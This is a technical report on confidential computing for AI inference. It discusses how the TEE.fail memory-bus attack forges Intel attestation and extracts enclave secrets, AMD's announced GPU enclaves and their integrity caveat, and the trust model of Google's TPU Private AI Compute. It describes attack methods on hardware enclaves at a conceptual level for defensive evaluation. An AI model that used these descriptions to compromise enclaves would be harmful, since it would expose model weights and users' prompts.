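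The GPU could in principle do the binding instead, by including the identity of its CVM in its signed report. A report borrowed from another computer would then fail the check, and the attacker would have to supply a real confidential GPU, which would make the fraud more expensive. However, the GPU would still have to rely on the CPU's signature to distinguish a real CVM from a fake one. The operator of a fake CVM could also read the weights and prompts as they passed through it, however well the GPU protected its own memory.

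### Which pairings are affected

The researchers demonstrated different things for Intel and AMD, and they tested attestation only with NVIDIA's GPUs.

| Pairing | Forged CPU report | Secrets extracted from a CPU enclave | GPU check passed without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel CPU, NVIDIA GPU | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Demonstrated |
| AMD CPU, NVIDIA GPU | Not demonstrated | Demonstrated on Zen 5 | Not tested |
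| AMD CPU, AMD accelerator | Not demonstrated | Demonstrated on Zen 5 | Not tested |

The Intel and NVIDIA pairing is the worst affected. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as the affected platforms. These include both Intel families on NVIDIA's support list, so a customer can't avoid the problem by choosing a different supported Intel CPU.

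With an AMD CPU and an NVIDIA GPU, the attacker has no published way to impersonate a CVM, but may be able to steal secrets from a genuine one. The CVM holds the prompts, the key that decrypts the weights, and the session keys it shares with the GPU. TEE.fail extracted a different kind of key, so it is unknown whether its method would work on these. Meta, which uses SEV-SNP, told Goodin that WhatsApp's system has extra protections that would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, but it did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from AMD's enclave.

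The AMD CPUs on NVIDIA's support list, Milan and Genoa, are older than the Zen 5 model that the researchers attacked and lack its feature for hiding encrypted memory. The attack on a newer chip doesn't show that the older ones are safer. Milan also uses the older DDR4 memory, which an earlier physical attack, Battering RAM, exploited.

An AMD accelerator in a server with an AMD CPU also depends on SEV-SNP if its data passes through the CVM in readable form. Using one manufacturer for both parts doesn't remove this dependence, because an accelerator is no better at detecting a compromised CVM when the same company made the CPU.

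### Two GPU vendors, one kind of memory encryption

Intel's and AMD's enclaves share a weakness because both companies made the same compromise, using deterministic memory encryption. The same data, encrypted with the same key at the same memory address, always produces the same ciphertext. If a program stores "yes" at an address today and again tomorrow, an observer can see that the value is the same without being able to read it. An attacker can combine such observations to recover a key.

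Randomised encryption hides these repetitions. Intel used it in its early enclaves, which protected at most a few hundred megabytes. A server enclave may need a terabyte or more, and randomised encryption at that scale slows the machine considerably. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) likewise describes the repeated ciphertexts as a tradeoff made to protect terabytes of memory.

Suppose a company splits a model's layers between NVIDIA GPUs in Intel servers and AMD accelerators in AMD servers. An attacker who has learned to exploit deterministic encryption on one server already knows much of what he needs to attack the other, even though the two trust chains rely on accelerators, CPUs and signing keys from different companies.

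If each chain still has a 5% chance of breaking, but four of those five percentage points come from an attacker who can reach both sets of servers and use the same technique on both, the chance that both chains break is about 4%, which is 16 times the 0.25% for independent breaks. Buying GPUs from a second vendor has then given the company very little extra protection for its weights.

Placing the two halves of the model with separate operators would help more. An attacker who works in one company's data centre has no physical access to a server in another's, so breaking into both servers is harder even if their CPUs have the same flaw. Separate operators give less protection when a stolen key is enough, because someone with a key from any Intel server can try to pass for an enclave at either site unless the customer also checks which machine is answering.

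### The manufacturers' replies

Intel says in its notice that TEE.fail does not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that fully protecting memory against physical attacks would make the hardware significantly more expensive to own. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations. AMD later told Goodin that SEV-SNP can mitigate attacks on memory chips while a machine is offline, but that attacks on the memory of a running machine are outside its threat model.

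NVIDIA replied less directly, saying that physical controls, in addition to protections such as Intel TDX, reduce the risk to its GPUs, and promising more details once the researchers had published. Goodin lists NVIDIA among the companies that exclude physical attacks, but also found it claiming that its protections work against "anyone with physical access to the servers". NVIDIA's white paper excludes sophisticated physical attacks, a category that looks narrower after TEE.fail, which cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of a comparable attack at about $170,000.

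These exclusions matter most to customers who bought confidential computing so they wouldn't have to trust the operator. HD Moore, the security researcher who runs the company runZero, told Goodin he was surprised that Intel and AMD would exclude physical access "when it's the entire point".

### Does a guarded data centre block the attack?

The Ritual engineer argues convincingly in the post that TEE.fail would be difficult to carry out in a large data centre. Google's have armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance. An attacker would need to bring in equipment, install it on a running server and take the results away, and several people would probably notice. Cloud companies also have a financial reason to prevent this, since a proven attack on a customer could cost them far more than they would gain.

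This argument applies only to servers inside the building. An attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key to forge a report, and a standard attestation would not reveal that the machine is outside a data centre. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers, told Goodin that users have no way to verify whether a server is in "a reputable facility or an attacker's basement". The guards therefore do not protect a developer whose key service accepts any valid Intel report. The service must also check that the request comes from a machine it knows.

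The guards also work for the operator, so nobody has to break in if the cloud company wants the data or a government orders it to cooperate. The Ritual engineer considers quiet legal compulsion more likely to succeed than a physical attack, because the company might not be allowed to tell its customer. The post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as rejecting the goal of removing the host from the list of trusted parties. She thinks confidential computing should instead make forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive. By that standard, enclaves can still be worthwhile after TEE.fail, though the attack's low price makes them less so.

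An AI developer that runs its models in its own guarded building is in the strongest position to protect its weights. Its users have the least protection, because the developer is the party they want to keep out and it controls access to the building.

### Proposed repairs and what had shipped by 2026

No update can repair the CPUs already in use. Intel has indicated that microcode, the low-level software it can update inside a processor, cannot change how memory encryption works. Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Programmers can reduce the risk by adding a changing counter to each block of sensitive data so that the ciphertext doesn't repeat. The counter would take up half of every block, so this is more practical for keys than for a terabyte of memory.

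Most other proposals add evidence of where a server is or who controls it. The simplest is a list of approved CPUs. Chuang and colleagues suggest giving secrets only to individual processors known to be in secure locations, and several blockchain projects were introducing such restrictions. Secret Network, one of the systems the researchers attacked, stopped accepting new machines and limited itself to a list of trusted ones.

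Intel has published a standard called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the operator signs a statement that it controls a particular CPU. Resetting the CPU gives it a new identifier and invalidates the old statement, so an operator can recover after a key theft. The Ritual engineer wrote that Intel hadn't yet released the tools to use the standard, and knew of no equivalent for AMD. Proof of Cloud, an alliance of blockchain projects, instead has people confirm in person that a given provider controls a given processor. Only this manual stage was working at the time of the post.

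Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, developed an automatic check that the alliance plans to use later. It combines the TDX report with a second report, issued under a certificate from the cloud provider, from a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that records what software a machine starts. The verifier compares the measurements in the two reports to establish that both come from the same physical machine. An attacker with a stolen Intel key would then also need the provider's certificate. If the check confirms that the CVM is in a guarded building, a customer also has better reason to believe the CVM's evidence about the GPU.

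The design works only if the provider is honest about the building. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a neutral third party that would lose too much by attacking its own customers. Their approach helps against an outsider or a small hosting company that pretends to be a large one, but not against a cloud provider that decides to attack.

Some cloud companies already offer part of this evidence. Rezabek (2026), an engineer at Ritual, cites Microsoft's attestation service and the certificates that Google signs for its virtual security modules. According to Rezabek, Google does not sign a statement tying a TDX or SEV-SNP report to its own data centres, though it was reportedly working on one for TDX. Microsoft does sign such evidence, but the software layer it places beneath the customer's virtual machine makes independent checks harder.

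There are fewer options for AMD servers. The method of Rezabek and colleagues needs a record of the software that loads after a CVM starts, but SEV-SNP measures only the initial launch. A company that adds AMD servers as its second trust chain would have to rely mainly on the cloud provider's statements, or on a list of processors that the company has checked itself.

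## AMD's Instinct GPUs and the MI455X enclave

AMD sells its data-centre GPUs under the name Instinct. AMD also makes server CPUs, so a company could build a trust chain from AMD parts alone. The MI350 series, released in 2025, has several security features but apparently no enclave on the GPU. AMD says the MI455X, launched in July 2026, has one.

Almost all the evidence for the MI455X enclave up to November 2026 comes from AMD's own statements. An announcement is weak evidence for a security feature. Customers can't use the feature until the manufacturer publishes the software, the expected measurements and a list of configurations that work, and nobody knows how well it resists attack until outsiders have tried to break it. AMD warns at the start of its 2023 paper on confidential devices that its descriptions are goals, which finished products may not meet.

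### What the MI350 series protects

AMD's May 2025 datasheet for the MI350X lists secure boot, secure updates, and device identity and attestation based on the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE). Secure boot and secure updates should stop the GPU from running firmware that AMD has not signed. DICE gives each GPU an identity that depends on its firmware. The chip derives a key from its own secret and a measurement of the first firmware it loads. If someone changes that firmware, the key changes and the chip can't produce the signature a verifier expects.

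These features prove that a GPU is genuine, but they don't limit what its operator can do with it. Without an enclave, a genuine MI350X with approved firmware still executes commands from the host's driver, which could include copying out its memory.

The datasheet also describes sharing a GPU through SR-IOV, a standard that lets one physical device appear as several virtual ones. The host assigns each one to a different virtual machine. An MI350X can serve up to eight virtual machines this way, with 36 GB of memory each, and isolates them from one another. But the host's driver keeps control of the physical device, as AMD explains in its 2023 paper, so the isolation protects tenants from each other more than from the operator.

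AMD also lists security for the Infinity Fabric links that connect the eight GPUs in a server. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode has the opposite strengths, since it blocks the host from reading GPU memory but leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted. NVIDIA's approach is better for a customer who distrusts the operator, because an operator who can read GPU memory doesn't need to intercept that traffic.

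### Whether the MI350P computes inside the enclave

The MI350P is a version of the same GPU on a PCIe card, with 144 GB of memory, for ordinary servers. In a May brochure, AMD (2026) invites customers to pair it with EPYC 9005 CPUs for "Confidential AI using AMD SEV" and says the combination secures data in use inside enclaves. The GPU probably doesn't work inside the protection of the confidential virtual machine (CVM), though a buyer could easily read the brochure that way.

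SEV is a CPU feature that encrypts a virtual machine's data in the server's main memory. A GPU can join a CVM only if it supports TDISP, the standard by which a CVM admits a device, or has its own protocol, as NVIDIA's GPUs do. The brochure mentions neither. AMD's *Protecting the Public Sector with Confidential Computing* (2026), published a month earlier, says that the MI400 family, which includes the MI455X, extends the trusted domain "to encompass the GPU, via TDISP". It makes no such claim for the MI350 series, and the wording implies that the trusted domain did not include the GPU before. The EPYC 9005 supports Trusted I/O, AMD's name for admitting devices to a CVM, but the device must support it too.

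If only the CPU is protected, the operator can read the prompt as soon as the CVM passes it to the GPU. The CVM can decrypt the user's request and split it into tokens in private memory, but it must then put the tokens, in a form the GPU can use, in shared memory, where the host can read them. The weights take the same route. The CVM would still protect work that stays on the CPU, though not the model's own computation on the GPU. CPU protection matters for AI agents that handle credentials and customer records. AMD (2026) made that case in a July session on agents, calling EPYC CPUs with SEV a "production-proven" foundation.

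### SEV-TIO, the CPU's half of the connection

SEV-TIO is AMD's implementation of TDISP in its CPUs. Every TDISP device goes through the same checks of its certificates, report and register map. SEV-TIO also enforces the results of these checks when the hypervisor is hostile.

The AMD Secure Processor, a small processor inside each EPYC CPU, negotiates with the device through the host, because the host's software controls the registers that carry the messages. The host delivers each message and returns the reply. The Secure Processor and the device agree on keys before doing anything else, so the host can delay or discard their messages but cannot read or forge them.

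SEV-SNP already keeps a Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of each page of memory. When a device tries to read or write memory, a circuit called the IOMMU translates the address and checks this table. SEV-TIO adds a second table that records which CVM each device belongs to. The Secure Processor fills in this second table, and the hypervisor can't write to it. If a host assigns a GPU to one customer's CVM and then tries to make the GPU read another customer's memory, the IOMMU finds that the device and the page belong to different CVMs and blocks the access.

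The device itself moves between four states:

- **Unlocked:** the host can configure the device as it likes, but the device cannot touch private memory.
- **Locked:** the device freezes its security settings so that the CVM can inspect them, and does no work in the meantime.
- **Run:** the CVM has accepted the device, which can now use the private memory that the CVM has opened to it. The settings stay frozen.
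- **Error:** the device has detected something that threatens the CVM's data, such as an attempt to move its registers.

Before it returns to Unlocked, the device has to erase any data the CVM left on it.

The CVM must also check that the registers it writes to belong to the GPU, because the hypervisor decides where they appear in the CVM's address space. After comparing this mapping with the device's report, the CVM has the Secure Processor mark the pages as validated. If the hypervisor later changes the mapping, the mark disappears and the CVM's next access raises an error.

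SEV-TIO doesn't guarantee service, since the hypervisor can take a device away from a CVM at any time. It also leaves the GPU to freeze its own settings, keep the host out of its memory and erase that memory afterwards. The CPU can't observe whether the GPU does these things, so a customer relies on AMD's GPU firmware to do them.

### The MI455X as AMD describes it

The MI455X has 432 GB of high-bandwidth memory in its package. AMD builds it into Helios, a 72-GPU rack with 18 trays, each holding four GPUs and one EPYC 9006 CPU.

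AMD's July 2026 architecture paper lists a silicon root of trust, support for SPDM, and a trusted execution environment, or enclave, with Trusted I/O. NVIDIA's driver also uses SPDM to open its encrypted session with a GPU. The enclave is the GPU's half of SEV-TIO, and AMD says it means a virtual machine need not trust the host's operating system. AMD's July 2026 brochure for Helios also lists runtime attestation, which lets a customer check a device while it is working as well as when it starts.

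AMD describes the MI455X enclave in a few short paragraphs of a 24-page paper. It doesn't explain how the GPU keeps the host out of its memory, how much of the memory is protected, or what the attestation report contains. Gu and colleagues had to work out these details for the H100 by experiment, and could see little beyond its open-source driver. Researchers who try the same with the MI455X may have an easier time, because much of ROCm, AMD's counterpart to NVIDIA's CUDA, is open source. In its paper on the MI350 architecture, AMD promotes this openness as a way for anyone to inspect the software. Researchers might therefore be able to follow the launch of a program on the GPU, which Gu and colleagues could not do inside CUDA, but the open software would not show them what the GPU's firmware does.

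Helios is unusual in connecting the CPU and GPU over Infinity Fabric, which Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly* describes as a replacement for PCIe on this path. TDISP and the encryption standard IDE are both part of PCIe. AMD can send TDISP's messages over another connection, but it needs something other than PCIe IDE to encrypt the data. It advertises "universal link encryption" for Helios, which presumably covers this link. The three flaws that the CERT Coordination Center reported in IDE may therefore not apply, though AMD's replacement hasn't had the public scrutiny that uncovered them.

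Infinity Fabric also gives the CPU direct, cached access to the GPU's memory. This is useful for sharing a KV cache, but the protections have to cover this path too. An H100 can block all direct host reads of its protected memory, while an MI455X that lets its own CVM read GPU memory directly has to distinguish those reads from the hypervisor's.

AMD puts an encryption unit in each GPU's interface to the other GPUs. It can protect the traffic with AES-256-GCM, the method NVIDIA uses on its PCIe link. This encryption matters more in Helios than in an eight-GPU server because all traffic between Helios GPUs goes through 12 Ethernet switches, often made by Broadcom. If the data stays encrypted from one GPU to the next, customers don't have to trust the switches with its contents. Since the encryption is optional, they also need the attestation report to show that it is on.

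AMD lists "memory encryption" without saying which memory. A slide from August 2026 refers to SEV-SNP encrypting external memory, which would be the terabyte of DDR5 attached to each CPU. If so, the weights in the GPU's own package are probably protected by access control, as on the H100, and not encrypted. TEE.fail tapped DDR5 memory on an earlier AMD CPU.

A CVM runs on one CPU, so a model that uses the whole rack needs at least 18 CVMs, and the customer has to verify 18 CPUs and 72 GPUs before sending secrets. Many models would need far fewer. The four GPUs in one tray share a single CPU and have 1,728 GB of memory between them, enough for a trillion one-byte weights and a large KV cache.

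### The integrity footnote

AMD described the security of Helios in more detail at the Hot Chips processor conference in August 2026. According to ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios MI400 System Architecture at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), one slide showed confidential computing across the CPU, the GPU and the network card. In a footnote, AMD acknowledged that a hostile hypervisor could weaken some integrity protections on the "current MI455X", but said the data and the model would stay secret. The live coverage paraphrases this footnote and doesn't identify the affected protections. Even so, the admission deserves more weight than the assurance of secrecy, because a manufacturer has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product.

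Confidentiality means that an attacker can't read the data, and integrity means that he can't change it unnoticed. An attacker who can alter encrypted data without reading it can damage it blindly. AES, the cipher in these systems, works on 16-byte blocks, so changing one bit of an encrypted block can turn 16 one-byte weights into noise. The model would then give worse answers or fail, and the operator could blame faulty hardware. The attacker can also put back an old copy of a block, which still decrypts because it was once genuine. Or he can interfere with the order of work, for instance by skipping a program that screens replies for dangerous content.

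Altering encrypted memory can sometimes disclose its contents. Suppose a server stores Alice's conversation in its KV cache, then reuses the same memory and key for Bob, a customer working with the operator. If the operator can restore the old encrypted blocks, the model treats Alice's conversation as part of Bob's. Bob can then ask for a summary, which the server encrypts to his key, so the operator never has to decrypt the memory himself. AMD's statement that confidentiality holds implies that this attack is not possible on the MI455X, but the footnote as reported gives no reason to be sure.

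AMD has had this problem before. Its first version of SEV, from 2016, encrypted a virtual machine's memory but didn't reliably stop the hypervisor from rearranging it. SEV-SNP later added the Reverse Map Table to prevent this. ServeTheHome's use of the word "current" suggests that AMD may also fix the GPU in a later version.

The weakness matters least to a developer who worries only about theft of the weights, provided AMD is right about confidentiality. It matters more to a hospital that acts on the model's answers, or to a developer who has promised that a safety filter checks every reply. If AMD hardware computes the first half of a model's layers and NVIDIA hardware the second, any corrupted results pass to the NVIDIA hardware, which can verify who sent them but can't check whether they are correct without the layers that produced them.

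### What customers could use by November 2026

Helios was only beginning to reach customers. In July, O'Donnell's *AMD's Helios rack is finally shipping* reported that shipments would start later that quarter. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, discussed MI455X and Helios deployments with analysts on 3 November, according to Kovar (2026) in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*. The next day, Park Ji-eun (2026) wrote in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑* that AMD would increase production in the fourth quarter and, citing Reuters, that Meta was testing early systems. Outside researchers have therefore had little time with the hardware.

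Customers with a Helios rack would still need to know how to turn on its protections. NVIDIA publishes a table of supported CPUs and GPUs, signed lists of acceptable measurements, and a verification service. In its architecture paper, Helios brochure and launch announcement (AMD, 2026), AMD names no ROCm release that enables a confidential mode, no tool for checking the GPU's attestation, and no cloud service that offers either. AMD's separate Hot Chips talk on the GPU covered confidential computing only in its closing slide, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD MI400 GPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The cloud company TensorWave promotes the MI455X's memory, bandwidth and cooling on its page *Built for AI Factories*.

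The CPU side is further along. AMD lists Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle as clouds that rent out CVMs based on SEV. Su told analysts that cloud providers offered more than 540 types of virtual machine on EPYC 9005 CPUs, the generation with Trusted I/O, though most of these are presumably not confidential. AMD says that Trusted I/O on these CPUs depends on the platform and the device. The Linux patches of October 2025 did not yet include the step in which a CVM accepts a device.

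| Feature | Announced by AMD | Usable by a customer, November 2026 | Tested by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEV-SNP on EPYC CPUs | Yes | Yes, from several clouds | Yes, with successful attacks |
| Trusted I/O on EPYC 9005 | Yes | Depends on platform and device | No published test known |
| Secure boot and identity, MI350 series | May 2025 | Listed as product features | No published test known |
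| Enclave on the GPU, MI350 series | No | No | Does not apply |
| Enclave on the GPU, MI455X | April and July 2026 | No instructions in the launch documents | No published test known |
| Encrypted links between GPUs, MI455X | July 2026 | No instructions in the launch documents | No published test known |

Peddie (2026), in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*, reported on 16 November that AMD had added the MI450X to the MI400 family, with less memory but the same rack throughput. AMD announced encrypted links and secure boot for the whole MI400 series, but buyers should ask whether the integrity footnote also applies to the MI450X.

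### Pairing AMD with NVIDIA

If AMD's enclave works as announced, a company can build two trust chains that share no chip designer. One pairs NVIDIA GPUs with Intel CPUs, and the other pairs AMD's MI455X GPUs with its EPYC CPUs. An attacker with AMD's signing keys could impersonate any part of the second chain but no part of the first.

The AMD and NVIDIA systems still share some dependencies. TSMC manufactures both the MI455X and NVIDIA's GPUs, though tampering at the factory would be hard to carry out and harder to aim at one customer. Both chains use SPDM and AES-GCM, and both CPUs encrypt main memory in the repetitive way that TEE.fail exploited. The company would probably also run the same serving software on both. AMD and NVIDIA both support vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source programs for running language models. A bug that lets a crafted prompt take over vLLM would work inside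 either enclave, and attestation would not reveal it because the software would be what the customer expected.

If the NVIDIA GPUs are in servers with AMD CPUs, which NVIDIA also supports, both systems depend on SEV-SNP and AMD's signing keys. Researchers continue to find ways to attack SEV-SNP. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* describes attacks on it through Infinity Fabric, the interconnect that links the parts of an AMD processor. The MI455X's link to its CPU is also called Infinity Fabric. The shared name doesn't show that the link has the same flaw, but it does suggest where researchers might look next.

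The two CPUs would at least come from different generations. NVIDIA's support list stops at EPYC 9004, while AMD designed the MI455X to go with the EPYC 9006, so a flaw in one might be absent from the other. Suppose each CPU has a 3% chance of being compromised over some period and each GPU a 2% chance. If Intel CPUs host the NVIDIA GPUs and all compromises are independent, the chance that both chains break is about 0.24%. If AMD CPUs host both vendors' GPUs and every CPU flaw affects both generations, the chance is about 3%, since one CPU flaw breaks both chains. If the generations share half of the CPU risk, it is about 1.6%.

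TEE.fail forged attestation reports for Intel's CPUs but not for AMD's, so a company might reasonably think Intel's enclave is weaker and put its risk at 6%. The table shows how this estimate affects the weights. The last row assumes that a flaw in one AMD CPU affects both.

| CPUs under the NVIDIA GPUs | Both chains break | At least one chain breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, 3% risk | 0.24% | 9.6% |
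| Intel, 6% risk | 0.39% | 12.4% |
| AMD, 3% risk | 3.0% | 6.8% |

If a model's layers are split between AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, pairing the NVIDIA GPUs with Intel CPUs is much safer than using AMD CPUs throughout, even if the Intel CPUs are twice as risky. A thief would then have to break both chains to steal the whole model. If each vendor's GPUs hold a full copy, AMD CPUs throughout are better, because the weights are then exposed to only one CPU maker's flaws.

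## Google's TPUs in Private AI Compute

Google designs its own accelerators, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and runs its Gemini models on them. In November 2025 it introduced Private AI Compute, which lets a phone send personal data to Gemini in Google's data centres when a task is too hard for the model on the phone. The first uses were on Google's Pixel phones, where Magic Cue offers suggestions based on what the user is doing and Recorder summarises transcripts. *Private AI Compute* (Yagnik, 2025), the announcement by a Google vice president, states that the data stays accessible to the user and no one else, "not even Google".

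NVIDIA sells its confidential GPUs to companies that run them for others, so the chip's maker and the server's operator are usually different companies. Google makes the TPU, operates the servers and owns the model, so outsiders have fewer independent parties to rely on when judging Google's privacy promise.

### Following a request

The phone needs an anonymous token before it can send any data. A separate Google server issues the token after checking the device and its usage limits, and the phone can store and reuse it. The token lets the serving system recognise a legitimate device without learning which one it is. The phone then sends its traffic through a third-party relay, which hides its network address. Google's technical brief *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) presents the token and relay as a last defence, because an attacker who had defeated everything else would still not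 know which request came from their target.

The relay connects the phone to a frontend server inside a confidential virtual machine (CVM) on an AMD CPU with SEV-SNP. The phone and server open an encrypted channel using the public Noise protocol framework. The phone continues only if the server proves that it holds a secret key, which Google gives to servers that have passed its internal attestation.

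The frontend server decrypts the request and passes it to an inference pipeline, which also runs in AMD CVMs. The pipeline then passes it to the servers with TPUs. These connections use Application Layer Transport Security (ALTS), Google's protocol for traffic between its services. Before two servers connect, each checks the other's credentials, which Google issues only to machines whose measurements match Google's internal reference values. Gemini's reply returns to the phone through the same servers, which discard the prompt and the results when the session ends.

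The phone checks only the frontend server. It relies on that server to have checked the pipeline, and on the pipeline to have checked the TPU servers, an arrangement Google calls transitive trust. If Google's system gave credentials to an unsuitable TPU server, the phone could not detect this.

### "Comparable to a typical TEE"

The brief describes the TPU servers more cautiously than Yagnik's announcement does. Google writes that its "hardened TPU platform" has privacy and security properties "comparable to a typical TEE", and attributes this to TPU hardware that it calls the Titanium Intelligence Enclave. Titanium is Google's name for the security hardware across its data centres, which it extended to TPUs with the sixth generation, Trillium.

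Google's diagram shows SEV-SNP, AMD's enclave technology, only on the frontend and pipeline servers. It marks the TPU servers with Titan, a Google security chip. The difference matters because AMD's enclave and Google's hardened platform keep administrators out by different means. The Hacker News reported instead that both the CPU and TPU servers depend on AMD's enclave, and one sentence in the brief can be read that way.

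A CVM keeps out even the host's operating system. On a TPU server, as far as Google has described it, the operating system is among the things that have to be trusted. Google's protection consists of making sure that the server starts only an approved system and that nobody can log in to it afterwards. Several layers contribute:

- **The TPU.** According to elsiejang1, the seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, has its own root of trust, secure boot, and protected test and debugging features.
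- **Titan.** This chip sits on the server's motherboard between the memory that holds the start-up firmware and the processors that load it. It checks the firmware and gives the server an identity. Google's attestation starts from Titan and covers the software from the first code that anyone can change up to the operating system.
- **Software.** The servers run only programs that Google has signed and authorised. They have no shell, the command line that an administrator would use to look around, and Google allows no exceptions in an emergency. By default, no data can leave through logs, monitoring tools or crash reports.
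- **The building.** Google lists the physical security of its data centres among its protections against insiders.

A flaw in the TPU server's operating system could therefore be more damaging than the same flaw in the host of a CVM. An attacker who used it to take control of the running system would already be past the start-up checks, and Google hasn't described a hardware barrier that would keep the attacker from reading the prompts. NVIDIA's H100 has such a barrier, the firewall around its protected memory. The TPU server has no logins and few programs, which gives an attacker little to work with, so this doesn't make it insecure. But "comparable" is a judgement about the overall result and doesn't mean that the chip enforces the same protections.

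### What a probe could see

Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) defines the security perimeter against physical attacks as the chip's package and treats every connector, circuit board and cable outside it as untrusted. The threats it lists include rogue employees who freeze a memory module and carry it away to read, plug malicious hardware into a PCIe slot, or attach a debugging tool to the motherboard.

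A TPU server that fully followed this principle would encrypt its main memory, the link to each TPU, and the links between TPUs. Google has published much less about encryption in these places than about its network encryption.

| Where the attacker connects | Protection Google has described | What the attacker would probably see |
|---|---|---|
| Network between servers | ALTS encryption | Encrypted data |
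| Main memory of the AMD servers | SEV-SNP memory encryption | Encrypted data, with the repetitions that TEE.fail exploited |
| Main memory of the TPU servers | "Memory encryption", without naming the servers it applies to | Unknown |
| Link between the CPU and a TPU | Limits on which memory a device can reach | Possibly readable prompts and weights |
| Links between TPUs | None specific to these links | Possibly readable intermediate results |
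| Memory inside the TPU's package | None specific to TPUs | Readable data, if he could open the package without destroying it |

Limits on memory access stop a malicious card in a PCIe slot from reading the server's memory, but they don't hide the traffic on the link from someone who taps the wires. ALTS encryption doesn't hide it either, because it ends in the software on the TPU server, which has to pass the prompt to the TPU in a form the TPU can use.

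The links between TPUs deserve more attention than the other entries because a large model's partial results cross them constantly, as they do the links between GPUs. Google connects thousands of chips into a pod (9,216 for Ironwood), and a customer or service uses a slice of the pod as if it were one machine.

Google may have protections that it hasn't published. Its 2024 document claims in general terms that data inside a chip's package is encrypted, but elsiejang1 found no public documentation of memory encryption on TPUs. Finding out whether a probe on a TPU board would expose readable prompts means asking Google or waiting for a researcher to get the hardware. Google doesn't sell most TPUs to outsiders, so researchers can't easily buy one and experiment on it, as they did with the CPUs in TEE.fail.

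### What the auditor reviewed

Google hired the security company NCC Group to examine the service before its launch. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) covers selected aspects of the system, beginning with its architecture. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work between April and September 2025. According to NCC Group, they spent 20 of these on the software library that sets up the phone's attested session and on the attestation and encryption between the frontend and the model servers. They spent another 44 on the relay, the frontend server's source code, the rules for outgoing connections, and a log system called T-Log. The public summary took 15, which leaves 21 for the architecture.

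The consultants worked remotely, and their detailed reviews concentrated on software and cryptography. In these reviews, they examined how a TPU server proves its identity to the frontend, but they did not examine the TPU's silicon or attempt physical attacks on a server. Their approval is good evidence about the security of a prompt on its way to the TPU, but weak evidence about its security once it arrives.

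The consultants found a timing side channel in the relay that could, under certain conditions, reveal which user had sent a request. For example, an observer might match the times when traffic enters and leaves a relay. The Hacker News reports that Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many simultaneous users makes this matching difficult. They also found three problems in the attestation mechanism that could let an attacker block the service or attack the protocol in other ways. Google was working on fixes for all of them at the time.

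NCC Group concluded overall that Google had limited the risk of exposure well, "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". That reservation conflicts with "not even Google". The consultants pointed out that the system uses proprietary hardware and depends on Borg Prime, the central controller of the software that assigns programs to Google's machines.

Google could carry out such a decision without breaking any encryption, by adding an altered version of the TPU server's software to its own list of reference values. The altered server would pass attestation and receive valid credentials, the pipeline would connect to it, and the phone would still connect to the same valid frontend. A single employee couldn't easily do this, because Google requires signed and authorised software and keeps audit logs. The protection is therefore strong against a dishonest employee or an intruder,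 but much weaker against a court order addressed to the company.

### The published ledger

Before a program on the Private AI Compute servers handles traffic, Google publishes the program's digest, or hash, in a public ledger to help outsiders notice altered programs. An auditor who has examined a program can compare its digest with the ledger's entry to confirm that the entry is for the version they examined. But the entry doesn't prove that a particular server is running that version.

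An outsider would need the servers' attestation evidence to prove that. Google said in the brief that future releases would let experts inspect this evidence and confirm that it includes only programs endorsed for the service. It also planned more audits, and rewards for researchers who find flaws. Until experts can inspect the evidence, Google's attestation is mostly useful to its own servers.

Google is already more open about how it collects usage statistics, a smaller part of the service. It processes the individual records with open-source software inside AMD's SEV-SNP enclaves, and outsiders can verify that software's privacy properties. Doing the same for Gemini would be harder because the software that serves the model is commercially sensitive and the enclave would have to include the TPUs.

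### Do TPUs support confidential computing?

In a 2026 post, elsiejang1 wrote that Google's TPUs do not yet support confidential computing. This seems to contradict Private AI Compute, which Google had launched months earlier on TPUs with "enclaves" in them. The statement comes from a Confidential Computing Consortium workshop in October 2025, about a month before the launch. elsiejang1 had read two posts about Ironwood that suggested TPUs had the feature, but a Google representative at the workshop confirmed that they did not.

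The representative also said that Google Cloud offered NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, and that more demand might put the feature on the TPU's roadmap. She was evidently talking about a feature for cloud customers. Private AI Compute is an internal service, and customers can't rent its TPU servers, install their own models on them, or obtain an attestation report to check against values from an independent party. Both statements can therefore be true.

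Access is probably only part of the explanation. If Trillium had its own complete enclave, Google would have had little reason to describe the platform around it as "comparable" to one. In May 2024, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that governs its most capable models, had also listed "TPUs with confidential compute capabilities" among the measures for the highest security level. That level concerns theft of model weights, whereas the Private AI Compute brief is almost entirely about users' data.

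Google owns Gemini, so Private AI Compute doesn't have to hide the model's weights from the company that operates the servers. An outside developer that rents TPUs for its own model needs to keep the weights from Google and also prove to its users that nobody can read their prompts.

### What Google Cloud customers can rent

By November 2026 Google Cloud offered Trillium and Ironwood to all customers, but not in a confidential form. Google Cloud's CVM documentation, *Supported configurations*, states, "You can't attach TPUs to Confidential VM instances." A customer who runs a model on these TPUs gets Google's ordinary security and has to trust Google as the operator.

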